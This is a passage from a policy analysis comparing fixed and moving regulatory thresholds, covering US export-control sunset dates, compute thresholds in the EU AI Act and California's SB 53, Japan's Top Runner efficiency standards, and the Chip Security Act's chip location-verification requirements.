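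Here the expiry date did force decisions. Officials who wanted to keep the control had to publish a renewal every year, and they could not renew it indefinitely without either support from other countries or a higher-level finding. The condition about other governments was useful because a control by one country loses much of its value if buyers can get the same software elsewhere. GAO had looked for evidence on foreign supply in the computer cases and seldom found it.

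The expiry dates gave software companies less help with planning. A company knew when the next decision would come but not what it would be, and each renewal appeared at about the time the old period ran out. That may be tolerable for software companies, which can change their products in months. A chip designer who needs several years would have to plan through at least two renewals. A one-year term is better suited to a technology that officials do not yet understand than to a performance cutoff for products already in mass production.

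### The law that lapsed while its controls continued

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave presidents their main power to control exports of commercial technology with military uses. Congress gave the act an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the whole system periodically. The act lapsed on 20 August 1994, but the controls stayed in force.

President Clinton kept them by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign trade during an emergency. Congress revived the Export Administration Act in November 2000, but only until August 2001. President Bush declared another emergency three days before it lapsed again. The Senate passed a replacement that September by 85 votes to 14, but the House never did. Congress did not enact a lasting replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, until August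 2018.

The emergency powers also had an expiry date, since a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed this one every August by issuing a short notice. Neither expiry date led anyone to reconsider which products the controls should cover. The government kept adjusting the details and made most of its increases to the computer limits while the act was out of force.

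The lapse did cause problems. For years the emergency law carried lower maximum penalties than the act it replaced, and companies argued in court that the act's confidentiality rules had lapsed with it. Export enforcement agents also lost police powers that the act had given them and had to obtain them by other means. Officials therefore had a reason to want a new law, but the problems were not serious enough to make Congress pass one. In 2006 and 2007 Congress raised the penalties under the emergency law, which removed one of the best arguments for a new one.

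An expiry date puts pressure on whoever would lose something if the measure lapsed. The Bureau would have lost its control on image software, so it renewed the control every January for as long as it wanted it. Members of Congress who disagreed about export policy lost little when the Export Administration Act lapsed, because the president kept export controls in force without them.

### Moving a deadline at the last moment

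The government has also treated recent dates in its chip and export rules as easy to change:

| Date in the rule | What was due | What the Bureau did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule | Announced that it would not enforce the rule | 2 days before |
| 13 April 2026 | End of a grace period for chip designers in allied countries | Moved the date to 31 December 2026 | 6 days before |
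| 9 November 2026 | End of the suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Published the same day |

The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to firms that they own. The Bureau suspended it for one year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. This reverses the usual sunset clause, because the stricter rule returns if nobody acts. That prospect led the Bureau to extend the suspension by two months in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on the last possible day.

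All three changes eased the burden on exporters, so they did less damage than the sudden controls that cost NVIDIA billions. They still penalised the companies that had prepared on time. A firm that had built a compliance system for May 2025 had wasted some of its money and would have done better to wait. If this happens often, companies will learn to ignore a published date until the week before, and a cutoff schedule will lose most of its value as advance notice.

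Congress could make a schedule firmer by putting it into a statute, since the Bureau can't amend one. But a sunset clause in a statute would not necessarily lift restrictions when it took effect, because the Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date for its main powers and the Bureau can use them to restrict chips without a special law. If the 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act are a sunset clause, Blackwell chips would not automatically go on sale in China when that period ended. The decision would return to the Bureau, and so to the administration that the bill's sponsors wanted to restrain.

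## Compute thresholds for AI models: absolute and frontier-relative

Like the chip rules, laws on AI models can set a fixed threshold or a moving one, but they apply it to training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. This total depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that an NVIDIA A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak 16-bit speed. At that speed, 4,400 A100s would take twelve weeks to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's main law on AI.

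Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as did the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

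When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run now known, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, so the threshold has fallen to 2 percent of the largest run. The 4,800 limit for chips has fallen almost as far relative to NVIDIA's best chip.

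A frontier-relative threshold would be a share of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and neither law uses one. It is the counterpart of a frontier-indexed cutoff for chips.

### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each kind of threshold up to the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which admits a model if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the records for that year were probably incomplete. The method has four steps:

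1. **Project all the computation used for AI.** Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year. Another researcher's forecast had AI computation growing 3.4-fold a year, through more chips, better chips and a larger share of them working on AI. Kumar and Manning gave the slower rate three times the weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year.
2. **Set aside a part for training.** They assumed that 40 percent would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
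3. **Set the size of the largest training run.** It takes between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute. In the data, this share ranged from about 10 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2020, apart from an outlier in 2018.
4. **Divide the training compute by model size.** In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 8.6 percent to models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. The program assumes a similar division in future and draws models at random from each size range until it has used up the compute.

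Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times with different growth rates, shares and divisions. The table gives the median, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| End of year | All models above 10^25 | All models above 10^26 | That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
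| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed thresholds cover more new models each year than the year before. The frontier-relative threshold covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with ranges spanning 6 to 35.

The table's first two columns are running totals and the last counts a single year, which exaggerates the contrast. The median forecast for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25, about three times the 15 near the frontier. The yearly figure is the right one for duties a developer performs once, such as notifying a regulator. If duties last as long as a model is in use, the regulator also has to keep track of models from earlier years.

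Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 percent range. For 2023, they counted 54 models above 10^23 operations, 19 above 10^24 and four above 10^25, and the method's medians were 54, 22 and 4. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and several of the successes were counts of zero for thresholds that no model had yet reached. The year 2024 is a better test because they had left it out of the fitting. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the method with the true size of that year's largest model.

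### Why the relative count stays level

The stable count near the frontier follows almost entirely from the assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and the compute is spread evenly over model sizes, so that models up to half the size of the largest use half the total. This is the middle case in the forecast. Small models cost less, so the same compute pays for more of them, and adding them up gives the number of models within a factor F of the largest:

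N ≈ ln(F) / s

With s at 16 percent, the midpoint of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 15 models within a factor of ten, compared with Kumar and Manning's medians of 14 to 16. It gives 7 models within a factor of about 3, where their medians are 6 to 8, and 22 within a factor of about 32, where their medians are 20 to 24.

The formula does not include growth in computation, so the count cannot drift unless the market becomes more or less concentrated. If the largest run used half of all training compute, about 5 models would fall within a factor of ten of it, and if it used a twentieth, about 46 would. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

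The formula also explains the forecast for fixed thresholds. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, ln(F) for a fixed threshold rises by 1.4 a year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, as in the forecast.

In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11 percent a year and reaches 11 in 2030. In its other scenarios, the number is 3 or 56. Whether a relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady would therefore depend on how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

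### The counts so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, on a list that runs to mid-2025. This fits the forecast well, since mid-2025 is about halfway between the end of 2024, when the median forecast was 23 models, and the end of 2025, when it was 45. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 operations, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven models above 10^26.

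The list is too old to test the end-of-2026 figures of 77 and 24. Epoch projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both numbers come from the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Epoch's more cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its more aggressive one about 80.

The real numbers could be lower. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that large developers have invested heavily in more efficient training, and that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run in Epoch's 2026 summary, although a much larger one should have followed on the trend of fivefold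 growth a year. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than before or developers have stopped revealing their size.

The count could also be too low, because the database leaves out models that are not notable. This omission matters little when a threshold is near the frontier, but more as a fixed threshold falls behind. Epoch also lists 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. It has to infer many models' training compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

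Secrecy is a greater problem for a frontier-relative threshold than for an absolute one, because an error in one model's compute estimate can change the threshold for every model. Before February 2025, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it ninefold in a day. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only six reach a tenth of Grok-3's training compute.

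### Cheaper hardware and the risk of one model

Better chips let more companies reach a fixed threshold. At 16-bit speed, about 340 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could replace the 4,400 A100s in the earlier example and reach 10^25 operations in the same twelve weeks. But Heim and Koessler point out that a given level of capability still takes the same number of operations, however little they cost. Cheaper hardware therefore puts more developers above the threshold without changing the risk of a given model. Regulators can raise the threshold to spare small developers and reduce their own workload, but they then accept more risk.

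This argument is about the risk of each model, but the total risk probably rises as hardware gets cheaper, because every additional developer might be careless or fail to protect its model from theft. If so, a growing count is a poor reason to relax the rule, unless the regulator has too few people to apply it.

Few of the extra developers had appeared by mid-2025. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Most of the growth in the count came from large companies releasing successive models, and those companies can afford to comply.

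Better algorithms are harder to account for because they give reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. They let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to mark a level of capability would have to fall. They also let more developers reach that capability, which adds to the burden and is a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the threshold might need to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve, since society may learn to cope with models that once seemed dangerous. They also expect it to rise if experience shows that models above it pose little risk.

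A frontier-relative threshold doesn't directly account for any of this. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, it would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. The number of newly covered models could stay at 15 a year while the smallest of them uses 25 times as much compute. A developer could then train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4 and have no duties, even though nothing would have made a model of that size safer.

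That may be acceptable if the aim is to watch for unfamiliar dangers. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover because their abilities are the hardest to predict, and a relative threshold keeps regulators' attention on those models. But if tests show that models of a certain size can help someone build a weapon, the threshold should stay fixed even when much larger models exist. Kumar and Manning leave the choice open because it depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models.

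### Who may move the numbers

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block it. The article gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could justify a change. Heim and Koessler suspect that the hardware example reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper computation does not alter the risk of a model at the threshold.

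The Act sets no interval for this work, whereas the European Commission (2025) must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year. The Commission has also said that it could add thresholds instead of changing the existing one. It could therefore keep light duties at 10^25 and impose heavier ones nearer the frontier.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026. The EU did amend the AI Act that year, but the European Parliament's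 timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the purpose as fixing problems such as missing technical standards. The threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25.

Companies can ask for relief one model at a time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. This softens the effect of an outdated threshold, but officials have to examine every case. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The forecast's median works out to about two models per staff member for the end of 2026 and between four and five for 2028. The real workload will differ, since the Act does not cover models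 sold only outside the EU, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature, which would have to change the law, and the threshold is still 10^26.

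The department must weigh conflicting criteria. It must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development, which favours a threshold that rises. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A relative threshold makes both difficult if companies keep their largest training runs secret. The legislature also said that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need a further law.

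SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. If cheaper hardware lets a start-up pass 10^26 operations, it must publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a full safety framework. This lets California protect small developers without raising the compute threshold for large ones.

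### Where models differ from chips

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of that compute will pass today's largest run in ln(10)/ln(5), or 1.4, years. A chip cutoff set at 10 percent of the best chip's TPP takes 4.4 years to pass today's best chip.

A developer trains a model once, so a regulator can decide once whether the rules cover it. Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that a regulator would reset every three months. It would cover any model trained in that period that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing model. The developer would need to know the threshold for a single training run, whereas a chipmaker facing a similar cutoff would need to know it from the start of a chip's design until the last sale, which can be many years later.

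The rules also cover training done after a model is first trained. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later training toward the model's total. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Buyers can also link smaller chips to do the work of larger ones, whereas two models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^25. A frontier-indexed cutoff that exempts an old flagship chip therefore exempts every unit the manufacturer can still make, while a relative threshold that exempts a model covers that model and any copies.

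## Japan's Top Runner efficiency standards

Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based energy efficiency standards on the best product on sale. None of the chip rules and AI laws described so far works this way. Officials find the most efficient refrigerator, television or computer on the market, and manufacturers then have several years to raise the average efficiency of their products to roughly that level. Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, counts 32 kinds of product in the programme today, up from 11 at the start.

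Japan already had standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and cars under a 1979 law. According to the official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials had based those targets on what manufacturers told them, so the companies largely determined how strict they were. *The Top Runner policy concept* (Nordqvist, 2007) describes how new models had stopped becoming more efficient by the 1990s. Top Runner started from the efficiency of the best product already on sale, so nobody could call the starting number impossible.

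### How officials set and enforce a target

Each round goes through five steps:

1. An advisory committee chooses a kind of product that many people use, that consumes a lot of energy and that needs special effort to improve.
2. A working group divides the products into categories, agrees how to measure them and, with the industry's help, measures every model on the market.
3. The group takes the best figure in each category and adds an allowance for the technical progress it expects by the target year.
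4. It sets the target year three to ten years ahead, depending on how long companies need to develop and build new models.
5. From the target year on, each company's average in each category, weighted by the units it ships in Japan, must meet the target. The target applies until a new one replaces it.

The average lets a company keep selling some weaker models. If the target is 100 and a company ships 7,000 units that score 110 and 3,000 that score 80, its average is 101 and it complies. Nordqvist found that companies had instead withdrawn their weaker models by the target year.

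The most efficient product does not always set the target, because the working group excludes custom-made products, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and unusual technologies with a tiny market share. It may also disregard a leading model that depends on a design competitors have no right to use. For some products the target is a formula. The formula for televisions allows larger sets to use more electricity, because a single limit for all sets from 15 to 21 inches would be based on the 15-inch sets and would drive the 21-inch ones off the market.

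Penalties for noncompliance are light. The ministry first advises a company privately, then names it publicly, and can then order it to comply and fine it up to a million yen. Companies that ship few units are exempt; for computers, the threshold is 200 units a year. As of 2007, Nordqvist knew of no company that had broken the rule, although a few had left the market as a target year approached.

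### Two rounds of computer standards

For computers, *Top Runner Program* gives these results:

| Base year | Target year | Expected gain | Achieved gain | Achieved gain per year in performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2007 | 69% | 80.8% | 32% |
| 2007 | 2011 | 78% | 85% | 61% |

The gain is the percentage fall in power consumption per unit of theoretical performance, with power averaged over a computer's idle and low-power modes. A fall of 80.8 percent means that the average computer in 2007 offered 5.2 times as much performance per watt used in those modes as the average computer in 2001. An earlier target called for a gain of about 83 percent between 1997 and 2005. The next round used 2001 as its base year, before the earlier round had ended, which is consistent with Nordqvist's remark that officials can start a new round early when companies have already met a target.

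The performance figure is in MTOPS, the unit the United States used for its computer export limits until 2006. The 2007 target for a basic desktop was 0.0038 watts per MTOPS, so a machine rated at 10,000 MTOPS could use 38 watts. In the closest category for 2011, the target was 0.53 watts per 1,000 MTOPS, which allows the same machine only 5.3 watts. But a manufacturer could also comply by keeping the 38 watts and raising performance to about 72,000 MTOPS.

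The computer standard also has a fixed cutoff, which excludes machines of 200,000 MTOPS or more. This number is close to the American export limit of 2002 and was still in the 2015 guide. New desktops in 2004 reached up to 12,000 MTOPS. If their performance doubled every two years, the fastest would have passed 200,000 soon after 2012 and dropped out of the efficiency rule. Because the rule applies only to machines below the cutoff, a fixed number covers fewer ordinary products as hardware improves.

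### When the next reading comes late

*Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan, reports that household air conditioners became 67.8 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004 in the first round of standards, slightly above the forecast of 66.1 percent. Efficiency here is cooling and heating per unit of electricity, so the same work took about 40 percent less electricity.

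Results were worse in the next round, when wall-mounted units of up to 4 kilowatts improved by 16.3 percent between 2005 and 2010 instead of the expected 22.4 percent. The 2015 guide and Kim's slides both claim that every category exceeded expectations, although their own tables show this shortfall.

Officials then left the household targets unchanged for years. Nation Thailand's *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (2021) reports that the ministry was planning its first revision in 15 years, which would require about 30 percent more energy saving by 2027. Under that plan, a target due in 2010 would stay in effect for 17 years. Top Runner targets follow the market only if officials revise them, and they stay fixed between revisions.

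### Whether the gains would have come anyway

The computer results are weak evidence that the programme worked, because the measure improves whenever computers get faster without using more power at idle. A common PC processor of late 1999 was rated at about 1,700 MTOPS. About five years later, in 2004, new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is 3.5 to 7 times as high. The expected gain of 69 percent required only a 3.2-fold improvement in six years, so faster processors alone could have delivered it as long as idle power did not rise.

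Officials also deliberately build ordinary progress into the targets. Nordqvist explains that the allowance in step 3 reflects the technical development they would expect in any case. A company can therefore comply partly by waiting for that development. The target is still meaningful, because the average product usually lags well behind the best one and the rule requires the average to catch up.

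Televisions improved so quickly that their efficiency target hardly mattered by the time it applied. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied the standard that took effect in April 2012, using a score on which 100 means that a set just meets the target. The average score rose from 74.5 in 2008 to 140.2 in 2011. The average price fell by almost half over the same three years, so this market was changing fast for reasons other than the rule.

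Defenders of the programme can point to the stagnation of the 1990s, which suggests that progress sometimes requires pressure. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency in buildings, credits Top Runner and its labels with a 9.5 percent increase in appliance makers' spending on research and development. That figure does not measure electricity saved or separate the effect of the standard from that of the labels.

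The percentages are also a poor guide to total electricity use. According to *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* (2006), the government assumed that the average size and performance of products would stay the same when it estimated savings. If buyers move to larger televisions, each set can meet its target while households use more electricity.

### Holding back the best product

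A company that sells a very efficient model shortly before officials survey the market raises the target for its whole range, so it may do better to wait. Amano and Ohashi call this ratcheting down. Officials used data from an industry group to settle the 2012 television standard about a year before announcing it in February 2010. The Japanese television makers generally knew when this happened, which helped them judge when to release efficient models.

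Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015), in *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly*, work out what this incentive does in a simple market. Two companies sell in two periods. In the second period, neither may sell anything less efficient than the leader's product in the first. Solving their equations for one set of consumer preferences, chosen to give round numbers, produces this result:

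| | Leader's efficiency | Rival's efficiency | Average, weighted by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, either period | 8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| With the rule, first period | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| With the rule, second period | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |

The leader cuts its efficiency from 8 to 5 in the first period because its rival will have to match that level in the second. A lower standard lets the two products stay more different, which weakens price competition and protects the leader's profit. Both products then improve sharply, but the average efficiency over both periods is still 5, so total energy use is the same as with no rule. An official who compared the two periods would miss this and think the rule had worked. Consumers still gain in this model, because the standard makes the two products more alike and competition lowers their prices.

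The model has only two companies and one reading, and every consumer buys one product in each period whatever the price, so real markets could behave differently. Puller, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes the opposite incentive, to innovate so as to bring about a stricter standard that costs a company's rivals more than itself. Amano and Ohashi looked for both incentives in the television market. They estimated what it cost each company to offer its models, then simulated what the companies would have sold under different incentives. Holding back was common, and they found no sign that any company wanted a stricter standard. They attribute the second finding largely to the companies' similar costs, which meant that no company would gain much of an advantage from a stricter standard.

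They also cite an American case from the 1970s. Car manufacturers insisted they could not meet new emission limits, and the Environmental Protection Agency extended the deadlines. Two months later, a major manufacturer announced that it could meet the limits.

Manufacturers also sit in the groups that set the targets, and these groups meet weekly at the busiest times. Nordqvist regards their involvement as a strength, since companies that help choose a target and its date have less reason to resist it later. In 2005 Greenpeace proposed a German version with much less room for negotiation. Regulators would update the benchmarks every year by a set method, and each year's "good" level would become the required average five years later. Nordqvist objects that this would create far more work for regulators. Annual updates would also mean that a company always had some reason to hold back its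 best model. In Japan, a company can release its best model just after regulators measure the market without affecting the target for several years.

### What would carry over to AI chips

Top Runner's most useful feature for a chip rule is that officials measure the best product once and then keep the standard fixed for a known period. If they set a chip cutoff every three years at 30 percent of the best chip's TPP, NVIDIA's Rubin, at 140,000, would put the cutoff at 42,000. Manufacturers would have the same certainty as under a fixed cutoff, but only for three years.

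The drawback is that the cutoff jumps sharply at each reading. If flagship TPP keeps doubling every 1.32 years, the best chip will have a TPP of about 676,000 after three years, and the cutoff will be only 6 percent of that. The next reading would raise the cutoff to about 203,000 and release every chip between the old and new cutoffs at once, including Rubin. A longer period between readings would give manufacturers more notice but make the jump larger.

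An allowance for expected progress could reduce the drift, but a wrong forecast would do more harm than it does in Japan. If officials had assumed a doubling every 2.3 years, they would have set the cutoff for the end of those three years at about 104,000, half of what the faster rate gives. When Japanese computers improved faster than expected, the only effect was that the target was easy to meet. A chip cutoff would cover chips that officials had meant to leave out if the forecast was too slow, and exempt chips they had meant to control if it was too fast.

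The Japanese exclusions would help too. Without them, a huge experimental processor that sells a few dozen units could raise the line for everybody.

Top Runner differs from a chip cutoff mainly because it sets a level that products should reach, so a manufacturer gains by improving a weak model. A chip cutoff instead determines which products are subject to a requirement, so a manufacturer gains by staying just below it, as NVIDIA did with the chips it designed for China. Top Runner's averaging across products wouldn't work for chips either. An efficient refrigerator offsets the electricity that an inefficient one wastes, but a chip with location verification doesn't help trace one without it, and smugglers would choose the chip that lacks it.

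Companies' incentives when officials measure the frontier would also reverse. A television maker holds back its best model to keep the target low, but a chipmaker might release or announce its best chip early, because a higher frontier would free its older chips from the rule. It would hesitate only if the higher cutoff also freed a competitor's products. Officials would therefore have to guard against launches of chips that were barely available, for example by counting only chips that had sold in quantity.

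The Top Runner method is better suited to setting how well a governance feature must work than to setting the performance cutoff. Officials could identify the most reliable location verification on the market and give every manufacturer of covered chips a few years to match it. A company with a better method would have the same reason as the television makers to keep it off the market until officials had finished assessing what was available.

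## A duty to build features into chips: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give makers of AI chips about one year to meet requirements that the Commerce Department would set, whereas Japan's Top Runner programme gives manufacturers several years to meet a new efficiency standard. Congress has worked on versions of the bill since May 2025. The fullest recent text is an amendment that U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered to the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026.

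### What exporters would have to do

The original House bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, gave the department 180 days to require chips that "implement location verification". The version that went to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August extended the deadline to one year.

The June 2026 text keeps the one-year deadline but no longer insists on location verification. An exported chip must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another destination of concern. The department could accept any of these:

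1. periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
2. periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, usually from an American company that keeps control of them;
3. location verification by ping, using secure software or firmware;
4. another method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the third is certain to be a governance feature. The first two are weaker in some ways. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence beforehand.

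A ping works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 12 thousandths of a second later. The signal cannot have gone more than 1,800 kilometres each way, so the chip is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The chip must hold a secret key that nobody can copy, or a different machine in Singapore could answer for it.

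The bill does not direct the department to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) or any location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It is less clear whether the department could require either on its own, because the clause covers only what Congress "directs" it to do.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Deadline | Date | Step |
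|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on the methods the department plans to propose |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Proposed rules |
| 1 year | End of 2027 | Final rule, and the requirement itself |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Assessments of possible improvements |
| 2 years after each assessment | End of 2030 to end of 2033 | Last date to require those improvements |

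Manufacturers could therefore see the proposed rules only about three months before they had to comply. The first requirement would be limited to techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. Later assessments would consider stronger techniques, including their cost, their effect on performance, any new security flaws and the cost to a smuggler of defeating them on a large scale. The department would have up to two years after each assessment to impose an improvement, but it could do so as soon as the assessment was complete, so manufacturers would not be guaranteed any notice.

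### A line borrowed from the export-control list

The bill relies on export-control categories instead of setting its own performance cutoff. It covers products in categories 3A090 and 4A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security's entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them. It also covers products that reach the same performance but that the Bureau lists under related entries, for example because they use encryption. The original Senate bill used the same two main categories.

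If the Bureau changes category 3A090, it therefore also changes who must provide a security mechanism. Suppose it raised every limit in the entry to spend less time on licences, so that the entry covered only chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. NVIDIA could then export new H200s without the mechanism, even if nobody had considered whether H200 smuggling was still a problem. Lowering the limits would extend the requirement to manufacturers who had never planned for the mechanism.

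A change in licensing policy alone would not exempt a chip from the Act's security mechanism requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a path for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it changed how officials review applications but left the chip in category 3A090, so the H200 would still need a security mechanism.

The category includes the notification tier as well as the stricter one, so the duty would start well below 4,800 TPP and would cover NVIDIA's L4 server card. The H20 has more TPP than the L4 but would fall just outside the category because its performance density is lower. The letter requiring NVIDIA to get a licence for the H20 did not change the chip's category. Officials might still apply the duty to the H20 under another part of the definition, which adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but manufacturers cannot tell from those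 words which chips count.

Old limits would also affect buyers in more countries than under the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts sales to only a few. The Chip Security Act applies to exports to any foreign country, so an L4 sold to a British hospital would be a covered chip. The department may vary the method by region and company, which would let it ask less of buyers in allied countries.

The Commerce Secretary must "routinely modify" the definition of covered products, but the bill sets no interval for doing so. The only stated purpose of these changes is to limit the duty to products designed or marketed for data centres. That excludes gaming cards, however fast they become, but not cheap server cards like the L4.

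Foreign competition could also narrow the duty. Every year the department would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that the requirements don't cover. The department would give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver. This loosely indexes the duty to rivals' chips, but no formula determines the result.

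### The defence bill and the arguments over tracking

The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills in the Senate's planned package of amendments in July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks' website. By early December, leaders in both houses had agreed to include it in the final version. Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is consistent with the choice of methods in the June text. Negotiators had not released the combined text as of 4 December, so the details could still change.

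Supporters say the government cannot enforce its sales limits without knowing where chips go. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, cited smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Location checks would help with smuggling but not with remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely is still where its owner said it would be.

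ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its true location. ASF and GeoComply expect location verification to become the main method under the bill, ahead of inspections. GeoComply sells location-verification technology and would benefit if that happened.

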